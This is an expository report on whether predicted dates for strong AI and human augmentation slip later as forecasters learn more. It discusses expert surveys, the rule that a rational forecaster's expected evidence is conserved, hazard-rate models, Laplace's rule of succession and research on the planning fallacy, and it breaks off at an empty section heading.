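# Whether Predicted Dates for Strong AI and Human Augmentation Move Later as Forecasters Learn More

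## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A technology timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive, given either as a date or as probabilities over many dates. People have collected such forecasts for artificial intelligence since at least 1972, when the researcher Donald Michie polled the participants of a lecture series at University College London. Most of them expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take fifty years or longer, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, counted 19 surveys on the question.

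Many people believe that newcomers to a radical technology, such as strong AI or human augmentation, predict early dates at first and move them later as they learn about the difficulties. If that is right, a reader could add some years to any beginner's forecast, and beginners could add them to their own without waiting to learn the details.

The claim covers two groups of technology. Strong AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Human augmentation means technology that raises human abilities or lifespan well beyond the present range: life extension, brain–computer interfaces (devices that pass signals between the nervous system and a computer), brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain as software) and genetic enhancement.

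### Why learning might push dates back

People new to a subject can see its goal but not yet many of the obstacles, which they discover as they study it. At a 2006 meeting marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", summed up its history by saying "AI was harder than we thought". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) suggests why beginners would miss the difficulty. People see, walk and hold conversations without effort and are unaware of the work their brains do, so they don't count these abilities as obstacles until someone tries to build them. A related error is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

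In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" in brain science, where understanding the brain gets harder as knowledge grows because closer study reveals more variation among its neurons. The passage, which appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI by 2045. Dettmers (2015) similarly objected that Kurzweil had estimated the brain's computing power from the neuroscience of 2005. Researchers had since found that connections once thought to carry signals passively also process information, and that neurons learn even when they do not fire. Dettmers estimated that such discoveries raise the figure by many orders of magnitude, which would push back any predicted date based on matching the brain's hardware.

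*AI Progress Estimate*, written by Robin Hanson in 2012, used specialists' experience to estimate how far away human-level AI was. Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, guessed that his old field of probabilistic reasoning had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. A few colleagues with as much experience in the field roughly agreed. At a steady pace, 10% in twenty years leaves 180 years to go and 5% leaves 380, and Hanson concluded that at least a century remained. The assumption of a steady pace is the weak part of this estimate. Over the next few years he asked specialists in other areas the same question, and some gave different answers. One researcher thought language processing had come 20% of the way, two said that machines had already reached or passed human level at solving constraint problems twenty years earlier, and by 2016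 several reported a recent acceleration.

People still hold this intuition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) said big companies have been slow to use large language models because it is "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs", which people learn by trying to use them.

This is only an intuition, and there are reasons to doubt that it holds in general. An obstacle delays a technology only if it lies on the route that engineers take. According to a summary by the research project AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen held that creating the software for human-level AI would require understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. Someone who studied neuroscience would learn a great deal about why the brain is hard to understand but very little about how soon engineers could build a substitute. Study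 can also make a forecaster's date earlier. A beginner who thinks the present weaknesses of machines are permanent may start with "centuries, if ever" and predict an earlier date after learning more.

### Dates and time remaining

A forecaster's median date is the year by which they think the technology has a 50% chance of arriving. Time remaining is the gap between the day of the forecast and the median date. A slip occurs when the median date moves to a later year between two forecasts.

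A forecaster expects a longer wait than she did before only if her predicted date has moved later by more than the time that has passed. Suppose she predicts 2040 in 2010, then predicts 2050 in 2025. Her date has moved ten years later, but the wait has fallen from thirty years to twenty-five. If she had instead predicted 2055 in 2025, the wait would still be thirty years, as in the old saying that AI is always 20 years off. If she had predicted 2060, it would have grown to thirty-five.

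In real forecasts, too, the predicted date can move later while the time remaining shrinks. Zhang and colleagues compared AI researchers' answers from 2016 with answers from a new sample in 2019. The median date moved from 2058 to 2060, while the time remaining fell from 42 years to 41. The comparison is loose because the respondents were different and the definition had changed slightly, but it would be odd to call the 2019 group more pessimistic.

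In 2009, a commenter distinguished estimated dates from estimated time from the present in a discussion under a call for visiting fellows at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Readers were debating whether people tend to predict that the singularity, roughly the arrival of machines far more intelligent than humans, will happen within their own lifetimes. One reader asked whether people at the institute had found a link between age and predicted date. The commenter replied that young people did not seem to name systematically later dates. The commenter added that forecasters do revise their estimates as evidence comes in, and should, which is why the two measures have to be kept separate. Many people disappointed by the AI bubble of the 1980s, the commenter said, had both moved their dates later and lengthened their estimates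 of the time remaining.

In this report's terms, those people's dates slipped by more than the years that had passed. They had some reason to move them. According to Mitchell, the early 1980s brought commercial "expert systems" (programs built from rules that human specialists wrote down) and large state programmes in Japan and the United States, but by the end of the decade the hopes had collapsed. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. The 2009 commenter noticed that, as a result of that mood, researchers who had lived through the bubble had a strong taboo against making predictions, and their silence skews the public record. The commenter gave no figures, and when another reader asked for the data almost three years later, the reply pointed to a spreadsheet and a paper still to come. The remark is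 best read as testimony from someone who had seen many forecasts.

A published median date also depends on how the survey words its questions, which has nothing to do with learning. Many surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its 2023 survey, the combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents, who were asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, put the same chance at 2116. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put HLMI 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

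The predicted date also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and average the curves, while Zhang and colleagues built one curve from the median parameters of the individual curves. Applied to the same 2016 survey, the first method now gives 2061 and the second gives 2058. A plain average of dates is worse, because answers can run thousands of years late but only a few years early. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and their paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a median answer of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for a 50% chance of HLMI. A slip of two or three years between surveys that use different methods is therefore not evidence that forecasts have moved later.

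### Four ways of learning more

"Learning more" can mean at least four things, and they call for different data.

Predicted dates can move later simply because time passes without the technology arriving. A forecaster who had put some probability on the 2010s must reassign it once the 2010s are over, so the median date moves later even if nobody has learned anything new about how hard the work is. The size of the shift depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the technology arrives in the next year given that it has not arrived yet. No survey isolates this effect, because forecasters also receive new information as time passes. However, one can calculate the expected shift from the forecaster's original probabilities and subtract it from the shift that the surveys show.

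Some of the news about AI progress in 2025 was disappointing. AI companies had trained models to reason step by step, but the gains in mathematics, logic and coding did not carry over to chores such as booking a flight. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* mentions a senior employee of an AI company whose timeline grew longer for that reason. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the most common name for strong AI, though definitions vary.) The easiest way to track the effect of news is to put the same question to a new sample every few years. Grace and colleagues have done so, and the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, after a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

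Repeated samples have a weakness because the people change between surveys. A panel avoids this by surveying the same people again, and the two methods can give very different results. Besides their new sample, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 of the researchers who had answered in 2016, and this group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. Its time remaining grew from about 46 years to 57, while the comparison between separate samples showed almost no change. With so few people, the shift was not statistically significant, so it proves little about researchers in general, but someone using only new samples would have had no reason to look for it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, now runs a panel with monthly surveys, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists returned to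 a question about AI's effect on society that they had first answered in the summer of 2025.

Some forecasters may also know more than others. The natural test is a cross-section, which compares experts with others at one time. It is easy to misread because of selection effects, which are differences that come from who joined a group rather than what they learned there. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants of a conference on AGI gave a median of 2040, against 2050 for a group of the hundred most cited AI authors. Working on AGI may teach people that it is near, but it seems at least as likely that people who already think so choose to work on it, which is how the 2009 commenter explained the early dates of younger AGI researchers. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) put this effect at around two decades in the median forecast. That figure is a guess, but if it is roughly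 right, selection could hide a real tendency for expertise to make forecasts later.

Finally, a person can study the question harder. The best evidence here is a before-and-after experiment, in which people forecast, research or debate the question, and forecast again. The Delphi survey is an old form of this, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a more elaborate one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Over four months and four stages, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions) made forecasts and wrote out their reasons to persuade one another. In such experiments, learning can be hard to distinguish from deference, since a participant may move toward the group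 without having understood anything new. News during the four months could also have changed people's forecasts.

Forecasters also apply a looser version of this test to their own predictions. The AI Futures Project, which publishes a mathematical model of AI progress, reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its modelling and evidence had improved noticeably, while its predicted dates had moved only slightly earlier. The group gained new evidence and studied the question harder over the same period, so the effects of the two can't be separated in this case.

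### What counts as systematic

Predicted dates have undoubtedly moved later on some occasions. The claim is that they do so as a rule, which is harder to establish, and the answer can depend on the choice of period alone. Reviewing the surveys in 2022, Zhang and colleagues observed that forecasts had moved later since 2016, from mostly 2035–2050 to mostly 2040–2070. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts had moved substantially earlier over the previous five years.

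Fifty forecasters who read the same news and revise their dates the same way in the same month are closer to one observation than to fifty. Sarma and colleagues are reassured that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power agree, because they regard these methods as independent. The methods differ, but the people behind them saw the same AI systems released. A systematic tendency for predicted dates to move later should appear in several separate periods, including some when the news was good.

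There is a theoretical point as well. A forecaster who follows the rules of probability cannot expect to move in a known direction. If she gives strong AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, and is sure that a month of study will bring her down to 30%, she already has grounds for saying 30% today. In symbols, her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to end up there:

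P(arrival by 2040) = E[P(arrival by 2040 | what she will learn)]

The forecasting company FutureSearch argues in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) that a hunch about how one will next revise a forecast is a reason to revise it now. So if beginners' dates predictably moved later with study, by more than the passage of time requires, beginners would be making a mistake they could correct in advance. The rule applies to the probability that the technology arrives by a fixed year. The median date can still move later for as long as the technology fails to arrive, and a test of the claim has to allow for this before attributing later dates to forecasting mistakes.

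There are three competing hypotheses. If learning moves dates later, then panels' predicted dates should slip by more than the passage of time explains, people should give later dates after a period of study than before it, and experts should give later dates than comparable outsiders once selection is accounted for. If learning moves dates earlier, each of these differences should reverse, likely because outsiders underrate progress they have not followed. The third hypothesis is that learning has no fixed direction and dates move with the latest evidence. The forecasters whom FutureSearch followed fit this hypothesis best. The majority moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, most of those who revised in 2025 moved later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the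 same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, which is hard to reconcile with learning having a strong effect in either direction.

The answer could differ among the four kinds of learning. Predicted dates could move later as time passes, earlier in response to news, and not at all, on average, with study. A shift in either direction also doesn't, on its own, show that the new date is better than the old one. For example, a forecaster who moved from 2035 to 2070 after years of careful reading would have made their prediction less accurate if the technology arrived in 2036.

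## How far a date should slip when nothing has gone wrong

A rational forecaster cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower, on average, her probability that a technology will arrive by a fixed year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

The proof is short. Let H stand for arrival by 2050, and E for a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, such as a large AI project reaching its goal. Then

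P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is her average probability once she knows how the project went, so if failure would lower her probability, success has to raise it. Yudkowsky illustrates breaking this rule with a priest's 1631 account of witch trials, in which a woman's fear in prison counted as proof of her guilt, and so did a lack of fear. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she treats failed projects as proof that AI is hard and successful ones as proof of how much work remains.

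The rule fixes only the average change, so a forecaster can still predict which direction is more likely. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of someone who in January 2022 put Emmanuel Macron's chance of re-election at 60%. Good news for Macron might raise this to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. These figures average to 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad, so the forecaster should expect to move up two times out of three. By the same reasoning, someone who gives strong AI a 20% chance by 2040 should expect to lower that figure more often than raise it, but by smaller amounts. Counting how many forecasters moved later therefore proves little without also measuring how far each one moved.

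Large rises in a forecaster's probability must also be rare. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2023 that someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance should think it less than 50% likely that she will ever reach 2%, and less than 10% likely that she will ever reach 10%.

### Why the median date moves anyway

Median dates do not follow this rule, because each time a year passes without the event, the forecaster has to reassign the probability she had placed on that year. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* treats the passage of time as evidence, and proves that the probability of an event by a fixed deadline can only fall while the event has not happened and no other news comes in.

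The rule still holds because it averages over every possible future, including those in which the technology arrives early. In those futures, the forecaster's probability jumps to 100% and she stops forecasting. She publishes a revised date only if the technology has not arrived, so a record of revised dates leaves out the early arrivals that would have offset the later dates.

The expected slip in a forecaster's median date depends on how much probability she had given to arrival in the period that has passed. If that probability was F, her new median is the date by which she originally gave a probability of (1 + F)/2. For example, someone who had given a 20% chance of arrival in the past decade should now name the year by which she had originally given a 60% chance. In each case below, the median starts 20 years away, and ten years then pass without arrival or any other news.

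A forecaster who assumes a **constant hazard** thinks the technology has the same chance of arriving every year, for example about 3.4%, which puts the median arrival date 20 years away. If the technology has not arrived after ten years, the median is still 20 years away, so the predicted date has slipped by ten years. Radioactive decay works the same way, since an atom that has not decayed yet is no closer to decaying. The old joke that fusion power is always the same number of years away also describes this pattern, which is not irrational in itself.

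One can check that this forecaster has kept to the rule. At the start she gave a 29.3% chance to arrival in the first decade and a 70.7% chance to no arrival. If it has not arrived, she now gives a 29.3% chance to arrival in the second decade. Averaging over both possibilities gives

29.3% × 1 + 70.7% × 29.3% = 29.3% + 20.7% = 50%

She started with this same probability of arrival within 20 years. Anyone reading her forecasts after a decade without arrival would see only the fall from 50% to 29%.

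**Uniform distribution.** The forecaster is sure that the technology will arrive within 40 years and considers every year equally likely, so the median is 20 years away. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, 30 remain and the median is 15 years away, which is five years later than the original date. The hazard rises from 1 in 40 in the first year to 1 in 30 in the eleventh.

A rising hazard suits a technology that people build in stages. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* gives the example of India's nuclear arsenal, estimated at 160 warheads in 2021. India cannot have 200 warheads before it has 161, so the chance of reaching 200 in a given month starts very low and grows. If the hazard grows in proportion to elapsed time, the median date slips by only 2.4 years in the decade.

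**Uncertain hazard.** The forecaster does not know how hard the problem is, so she does not know the hazard. Ten years of failure make low values more likely, so her estimate falls. A gamma distribution, set by a shape and a rate, is a convenient way to describe her uncertainty. The average hazard is the shape divided by the rate, and a larger shape means she is surer of it. With shape 1 and rate 20, the average hazard starts at 5% a year, and the chance of no arrival within t years is 20/(20 + t), which reaches one half at 20 years.

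Each year without arrival adds one to the rate and leaves the shape alone. After ten years the rate is 30, the average hazard is 3.3%, and the median is 30 years away. The date has slipped by 20 years, and the technology seems further off than when she started. In general, after t years without arrival,

median time remaining = (rate + t) × (2^(1/shape) − 1)

With shape 1, the second bracket equals 1, so each year without arrival makes the remaining wait a year longer and the predicted date two years later. With shape 4 and the same starting median, ten years without arrival move the date about 12 years later. This is close to the constant-hazard result because this forecaster is fairly sure of the hazard.

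| What the forecaster believes | Chance given to the first ten years | Time remaining after ten years | Slip | Chance she now gives to the original median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard grows in proportion to time | 16% | 12.4 years | 2.4 years | 41% |
| Uniform over 40 years | 25% | 15 years | 5 years | 33% |
| Constant hazard | 29% | 20 years | 10 years | 29% |
| Uncertain hazard (shape 1, rate 20) | 33% | 30 years | 20 years | 25% |

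All of these forecasters began with the same median date and none made a mistake, so a slip of ten years over ten years is impossible to judge from median dates alone. It would be too large for someone who had believed in the uniform distribution and too small for someone with the uncertain hazard. A forecaster who had said "between 15 and 25 years from now" would have no reason to slip after ten years, because she had put no probability on those years. If a survey also asks for the years of 10% and 90% probability, a reader can estimate the expected slip. Some real slips look too large for any of these cases. The panel of AI researchers moved its date 14 years later between 2016 and 2019, when even the uncertain hazard would have produced a slip of only six years.

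A forecaster also cannot keep attributing the slip to a constant hazard indefinitely. If her median was 20 years away, the chance of 60 years passing without arrival was one in eight. After a wait that long, she should start to doubt her estimate of the hazard, which puts her in the position of the forecaster with the uncertain hazard. After a long enough wait, that forecaster's median time remaining grows roughly in proportion to the time already spent waiting. This resembles Lindy's law, the observation that the longer a technology or an idea has lasted, the longer it can be expected to last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that an expected remaining lifetime proportional to age implies a power-law distribution, in which very long durations are far more common than under a constant hazard. The gamma case has the same kind of long tail.

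### Study that takes no time

Now suppose the forecaster spends a weekend reading about the obstacles to strong AI. Practically no time passes, so the technology has no chance to arrive while she reads. Her probability for 2050, or for any other fixed year, may go up or down, but its average over everything she might find has to equal the probability she started with.

A predictable shift in predicted dates from study alone is therefore a sign of bias. Showing such a shift requires several groups of beginners who have read different things, because the members of a single group might all have read the same discouraging book.

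The proof concerns new observations, but a person can also change her forecast by thinking harder about what she already knows. Standard probability theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that a reasoner already sees every logical consequence of her beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) extends the rule to reasoners who need time to think. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which others can trade, and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If more thinking predictably lowered a price, a trader could repeatedly sell now and buy back later. The paper proves that for a reasoner who meets the requirement, today's probability approximately equals the probability she expects to hold after thinking longer. The result holds only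 in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so it describes an ideal and does not predict how a person will behave over a short period.

Median dates can also mislead when no time has passed. A forecaster might think strong AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, with a median of 10 years, or a hard one, with a median of 40 years, with a constant hazard in each case. Her overall median is 18.6 years. She then studies the question until she knows which it is, and her median becomes either 10 or 40. The average of those is 25, so she should expect her median to move about six years later, even if she is unbiased. Her probability of arrival within 18.6 years becomes either 72% or 28%, which average to the 50% she began with.

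The median shifts because waiting times have a long upper tail, so bad news can add more years than good news can remove. Lewis describes a related effect on the expected value of a long-tailed quantity. As a forecaster learns more, her expected value usually drifts toward the outcome she thought most likely, but occasionally jumps far out along the tail. Expected arrival dates would often make many small moves earlier and a few large moves later. An experiment on how study changes forecasts should therefore ask people for the probability of arrival by a fixed year, or at least not rely on median dates alone.

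### Forecasts based only on past failure

The uncertain-hazard case resembles a much older problem. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes a fixed but unknown chance of success on each trial and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After N failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2), and the chance of no success in the next N + 1 trials is 50%.

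*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies Laplace's rule to AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. If AI research began in 1956 and each year is a trial, 64 years of failure by 2020 give a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson counts 66 years of failure, which puts the median 67 years in the future.

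A person who had followed this rule from the beginning would have predicted 1997 in 1976, 2037 in 1996 and 2089 in 2022. Her date would have slipped by 92 years over a period of 46 years, although she had learned nothing about AI except that it had not arrived.

Davidson considers the rule much too optimistic. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. The chance of another ten quiet years is 67% if a trial is a decade and 52% if it is a year. They recommend a version that gives the same answer in any unit of time:

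chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one = 1/(1 + t/T)

The median wait now equals the time already waited. With T = 20, this is exactly the gamma case with shape 1 and rate 20. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version is also too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

Davidson's solution is to choose the chance of success on the first trial from experience with other projects. He looked, for example, at 11 major scientific and technological efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value, and stressed that the evidence for these figures was weak. A second parameter, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. If the first-trial chance is 1/N and there are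 v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the special case with N = 2 and v = 1. The number of virtual successes plays the same role as the shape of the gamma distribution. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, which make the median date slip by two to about four years for each year without arrival.

The median date can slip a long way while the near-term forecast hardly changes. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and one virtual success, the median in 1956 would have been 2255. By 2020 it would have slipped by 128 years, to 2383. Over the same period, the chance of AGI within the next 16 years would have fallen only from 5% to 4%. Davidson similarly concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036. Anyone who gives a very low probability of that must have expected,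 before the project started, that it would take centuries.

Davidson counted trials in years, but also by growth in researcher-years and in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Under his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts years, 8% if he counts growth in researcher-years and 15% if he counts growth in computing power. Each failed trial still lowers the chance for the next one, but when investment grows quickly, more trials fit into each year, which can offset the fall. He combined these versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% being plausible.

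These figures are starting points for a forecast. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, though he acknowledges that some people consider this evidence the most important. His model is useful here because it shows how much a date should move just because the technology has not arrived. Any further movement has to come from other evidence or from a mistake.

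### Testing whether revisions are rational

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a way to detect mistakes in a forecaster's revisions without knowing what she should have believed. The test is based on the martingale property, which implies that a rational person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. If she goes back and forth without becoming more certain, she is probably overreacting to the news.

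A forecaster's movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability, p. Her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. If she is rational, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

Suppose someone watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will land heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

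The test needs repeated probabilities from the same person for the same yes-or-no event. A series of expected dates is not enough, because Augenblick and Rabin prove in the 2019 working paper that any path of expected values, however erratic, could be rational if we do not know how uncertain the person was along the way. They suggest using the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known produces an average movement of 0.25, so reaching 3 takes about a dozen such questions, or more if the starting probabilities are further from 50%.

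When strong AI will arrive is a single unresolved question. Asking a thousand people produces plenty of movement in forecasts, but they are all waiting for the same event. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the problem with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, which has the same small chance of happening every day. An observer becomes slightly more confident after each day without one. If he wins, she seems to have become nearly certain with suspiciously little movement, and the test can wrongly classify her as irrational. Forecasters of a technology that has not arrived are in a similar position once their probability for a given deadline is below 50%. The test would work better on a large set of smaller AI questions whose answers are already known.

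Where suitable data exist, people tend to revise too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than three thousand forecasters who answered nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. *How Much Can I Make* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found a far larger excess in a survey of Americans' wage expectations, where movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty. Brown and Chan think careless or imprecise answers are unlikely to explain all of the excess.

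*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most AI news is probably weak evidence about when strong AI will arrive, so overreaction to it might make timelines swing back and forth more than the evidence warrants.

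Forecasts that swing back and forth are not necessarily drifting later, however, and Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests are better at detecting a drift toward one outcome. A simpler test is enough to measure the effect of study. Researchers can record the probability each person gives for a fixed year, both before and after studying, and check whether the average change, counting falls as negative, differs from zero.

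## How thinking harder changes an estimate

Further study should not, on average, move a rational forecaster's probabilities in either direction. But real people make predictable mistakes, and thinking harder can correct some and cause others. Psychologists have studied these mistakes in people estimating when they would finish a thesis, their Christmas shopping or a piece of software, and found that more thought made some estimates later and others earlier. The direction depends largely on whether people think of more steps the project requires or more ways it could succeed.

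### Steps and routes

Suppose a forecaster believes that strong AI needs three breakthroughs, and gives each an 80% chance of happening by 2050 if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all three is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

Another forecaster believes that there are three independent ways to build strong AI, and that any one of them would be enough. She gives each only a 20% chance of working by 2050. The chance that at least one works is

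1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 49%

The two forecasters almost agree about 2050, although one expects each step to succeed and the other expects each route to fail. If the first thinks of a fourth step and the second thinks of a fourth route, each with the same odds as the others, the first forecaster's estimate drops to 41% and the second's rises to 59%.

Dates behave in the same way. The examples here assume a constant hazard for each step or route. If three steps must follow one another and each has a median of 20 years, the whole project has a median of 77 years. If engineers pursue three routes side by side and each has a median of 60 years, the median wait for the first success is 20 years.

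Both calculations are easy to get wrong. Steps tend to succeed together because some advances, such as cheaper computing, help with all of them. A forecaster who multiplies their separate chances will therefore usually get too low a figure. Routes can also fail together. If a single obstacle could block all three, the chance that at least one succeeds may be little higher than the chance for a single route.

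### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy persists even when people know that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described it in 1979, attributed it to the kind of information people use. Someone who takes the **inside view** works out how she will complete this particular task, while someone who takes the **outside view** asks how long similar tasks have taken.

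In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested the idea on Canadian students. In their first study, 37 students close to finishing a thesis predicted when they would submit it. Four had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students had also predicted a date assuming everything went "as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half had finished even by then. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77).

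In another study, students spoke their thoughts aloud while making a prediction. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work, 3% about problems that might come up and 7% about past experience.

In the most useful study for the question of learning, 123 students predicted when they would finish a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who simply made a prediction expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, but this made little difference. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and describe how that could plausibly happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

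So people can know their own record and ignore it. Their predicted dates moved later only when they deliberately connected that record with the task. The third group's predictions were unbiased, because those that were too late balanced those that were too early, but they were no more accurate. Their average error was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students with no prompting.

The planning fallacy also concerns people's own work. When Buehler and his co-authors asked other students to predict when someone else would finish the exercise, the average answer was 8.5 days, longer than the actual 6.8. Most people who forecast strong AI are not building it, so this result gives no reason to expect their first dates to be too early. AI researchers are more like the students who predicted their own work, and the next section looks at whether experts in Delphi surveys are too optimistic about their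 own fields.

Roy (2014), in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, argues that much of the bias comes from memory rather than wishful thinking. People often remember past tasks as shorter than they were, and base their predictions on those memories. Features of the task, such as its length and how familiar it is, distort memories and predictions in the same way. Correcting people's memories is one of the few methods that have made their predictions more accurate as well as less biased. Roy accepts that motives sometimes matter too.

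Some evidence from software engineering supports him. In *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen and Faugli gave 14 senior project managers a standard optimism test and asked them to estimate the work in the same project. The correlation between test scores and estimates was only −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few people. In a second experiment, the most pessimistic of 25 students, by test score, predicted an A in an exam and got a D. In a related paper, *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke did find a link between optimism scores and optimistic predictions. Engineers who made optimistic predictions also tended to be less skilled and worse at recalling how long earlier tasks had taken, though much of the variation seemed random.

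If Roy is right, telling forecasters to be less hopeful won't help much. Experience may not help either, because he reports that people who have more experience with a task tend to underestimate how long it takes by more. His remedy is to correct people's memories of how long the task took before, which isn't possible for strong AI because nobody has built it.

### Listing the parts of a task

A 2004 study by Justin Kruger and Matt Evans is the closest experimental match to the idea that beginners overlook obstacles. They asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates. The researchers concluded that people do not naturally divide a large task into enough parts, so making a list reminds them of work they had left out.

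Later experiments showed that the effect depends on which parts are listed. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Estimates were lowest when the question mentioned italics and boldface, which are quick to add, and highest when it mentioned special phonetic characters, which are slow to add. Estimates fell in between when the question mentioned no parts, and only the italics group differed clearly from the other two.

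The order of the parts also mattered. In a second study, students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date. Their estimates were longer when the question mentioned the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, than when it mentioned the last, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people picture what comes after the mentioned part in more detail than what comes before it. Mentioning parts that people would have thought of anyway had no effect.

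The date a beginner predicts may depend on what she happens to read. A book about robot hands, which have improved slowly, would probably move it later, while an account of a problem that engineers solved in a few months could move it earlier. Neither would have much effect if she already had these examples in mind.

Listing parts might also have little effect on forecasts of strong AI because much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what the work involves. In a poster, Carney (2023) reported that listing parts lengthens estimates only when people are uncertain about chance events, such as a delayed delivery. A single poster is weak evidence for this difference, but the shopping experiment could not have revealed it.

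### Explaining how something works

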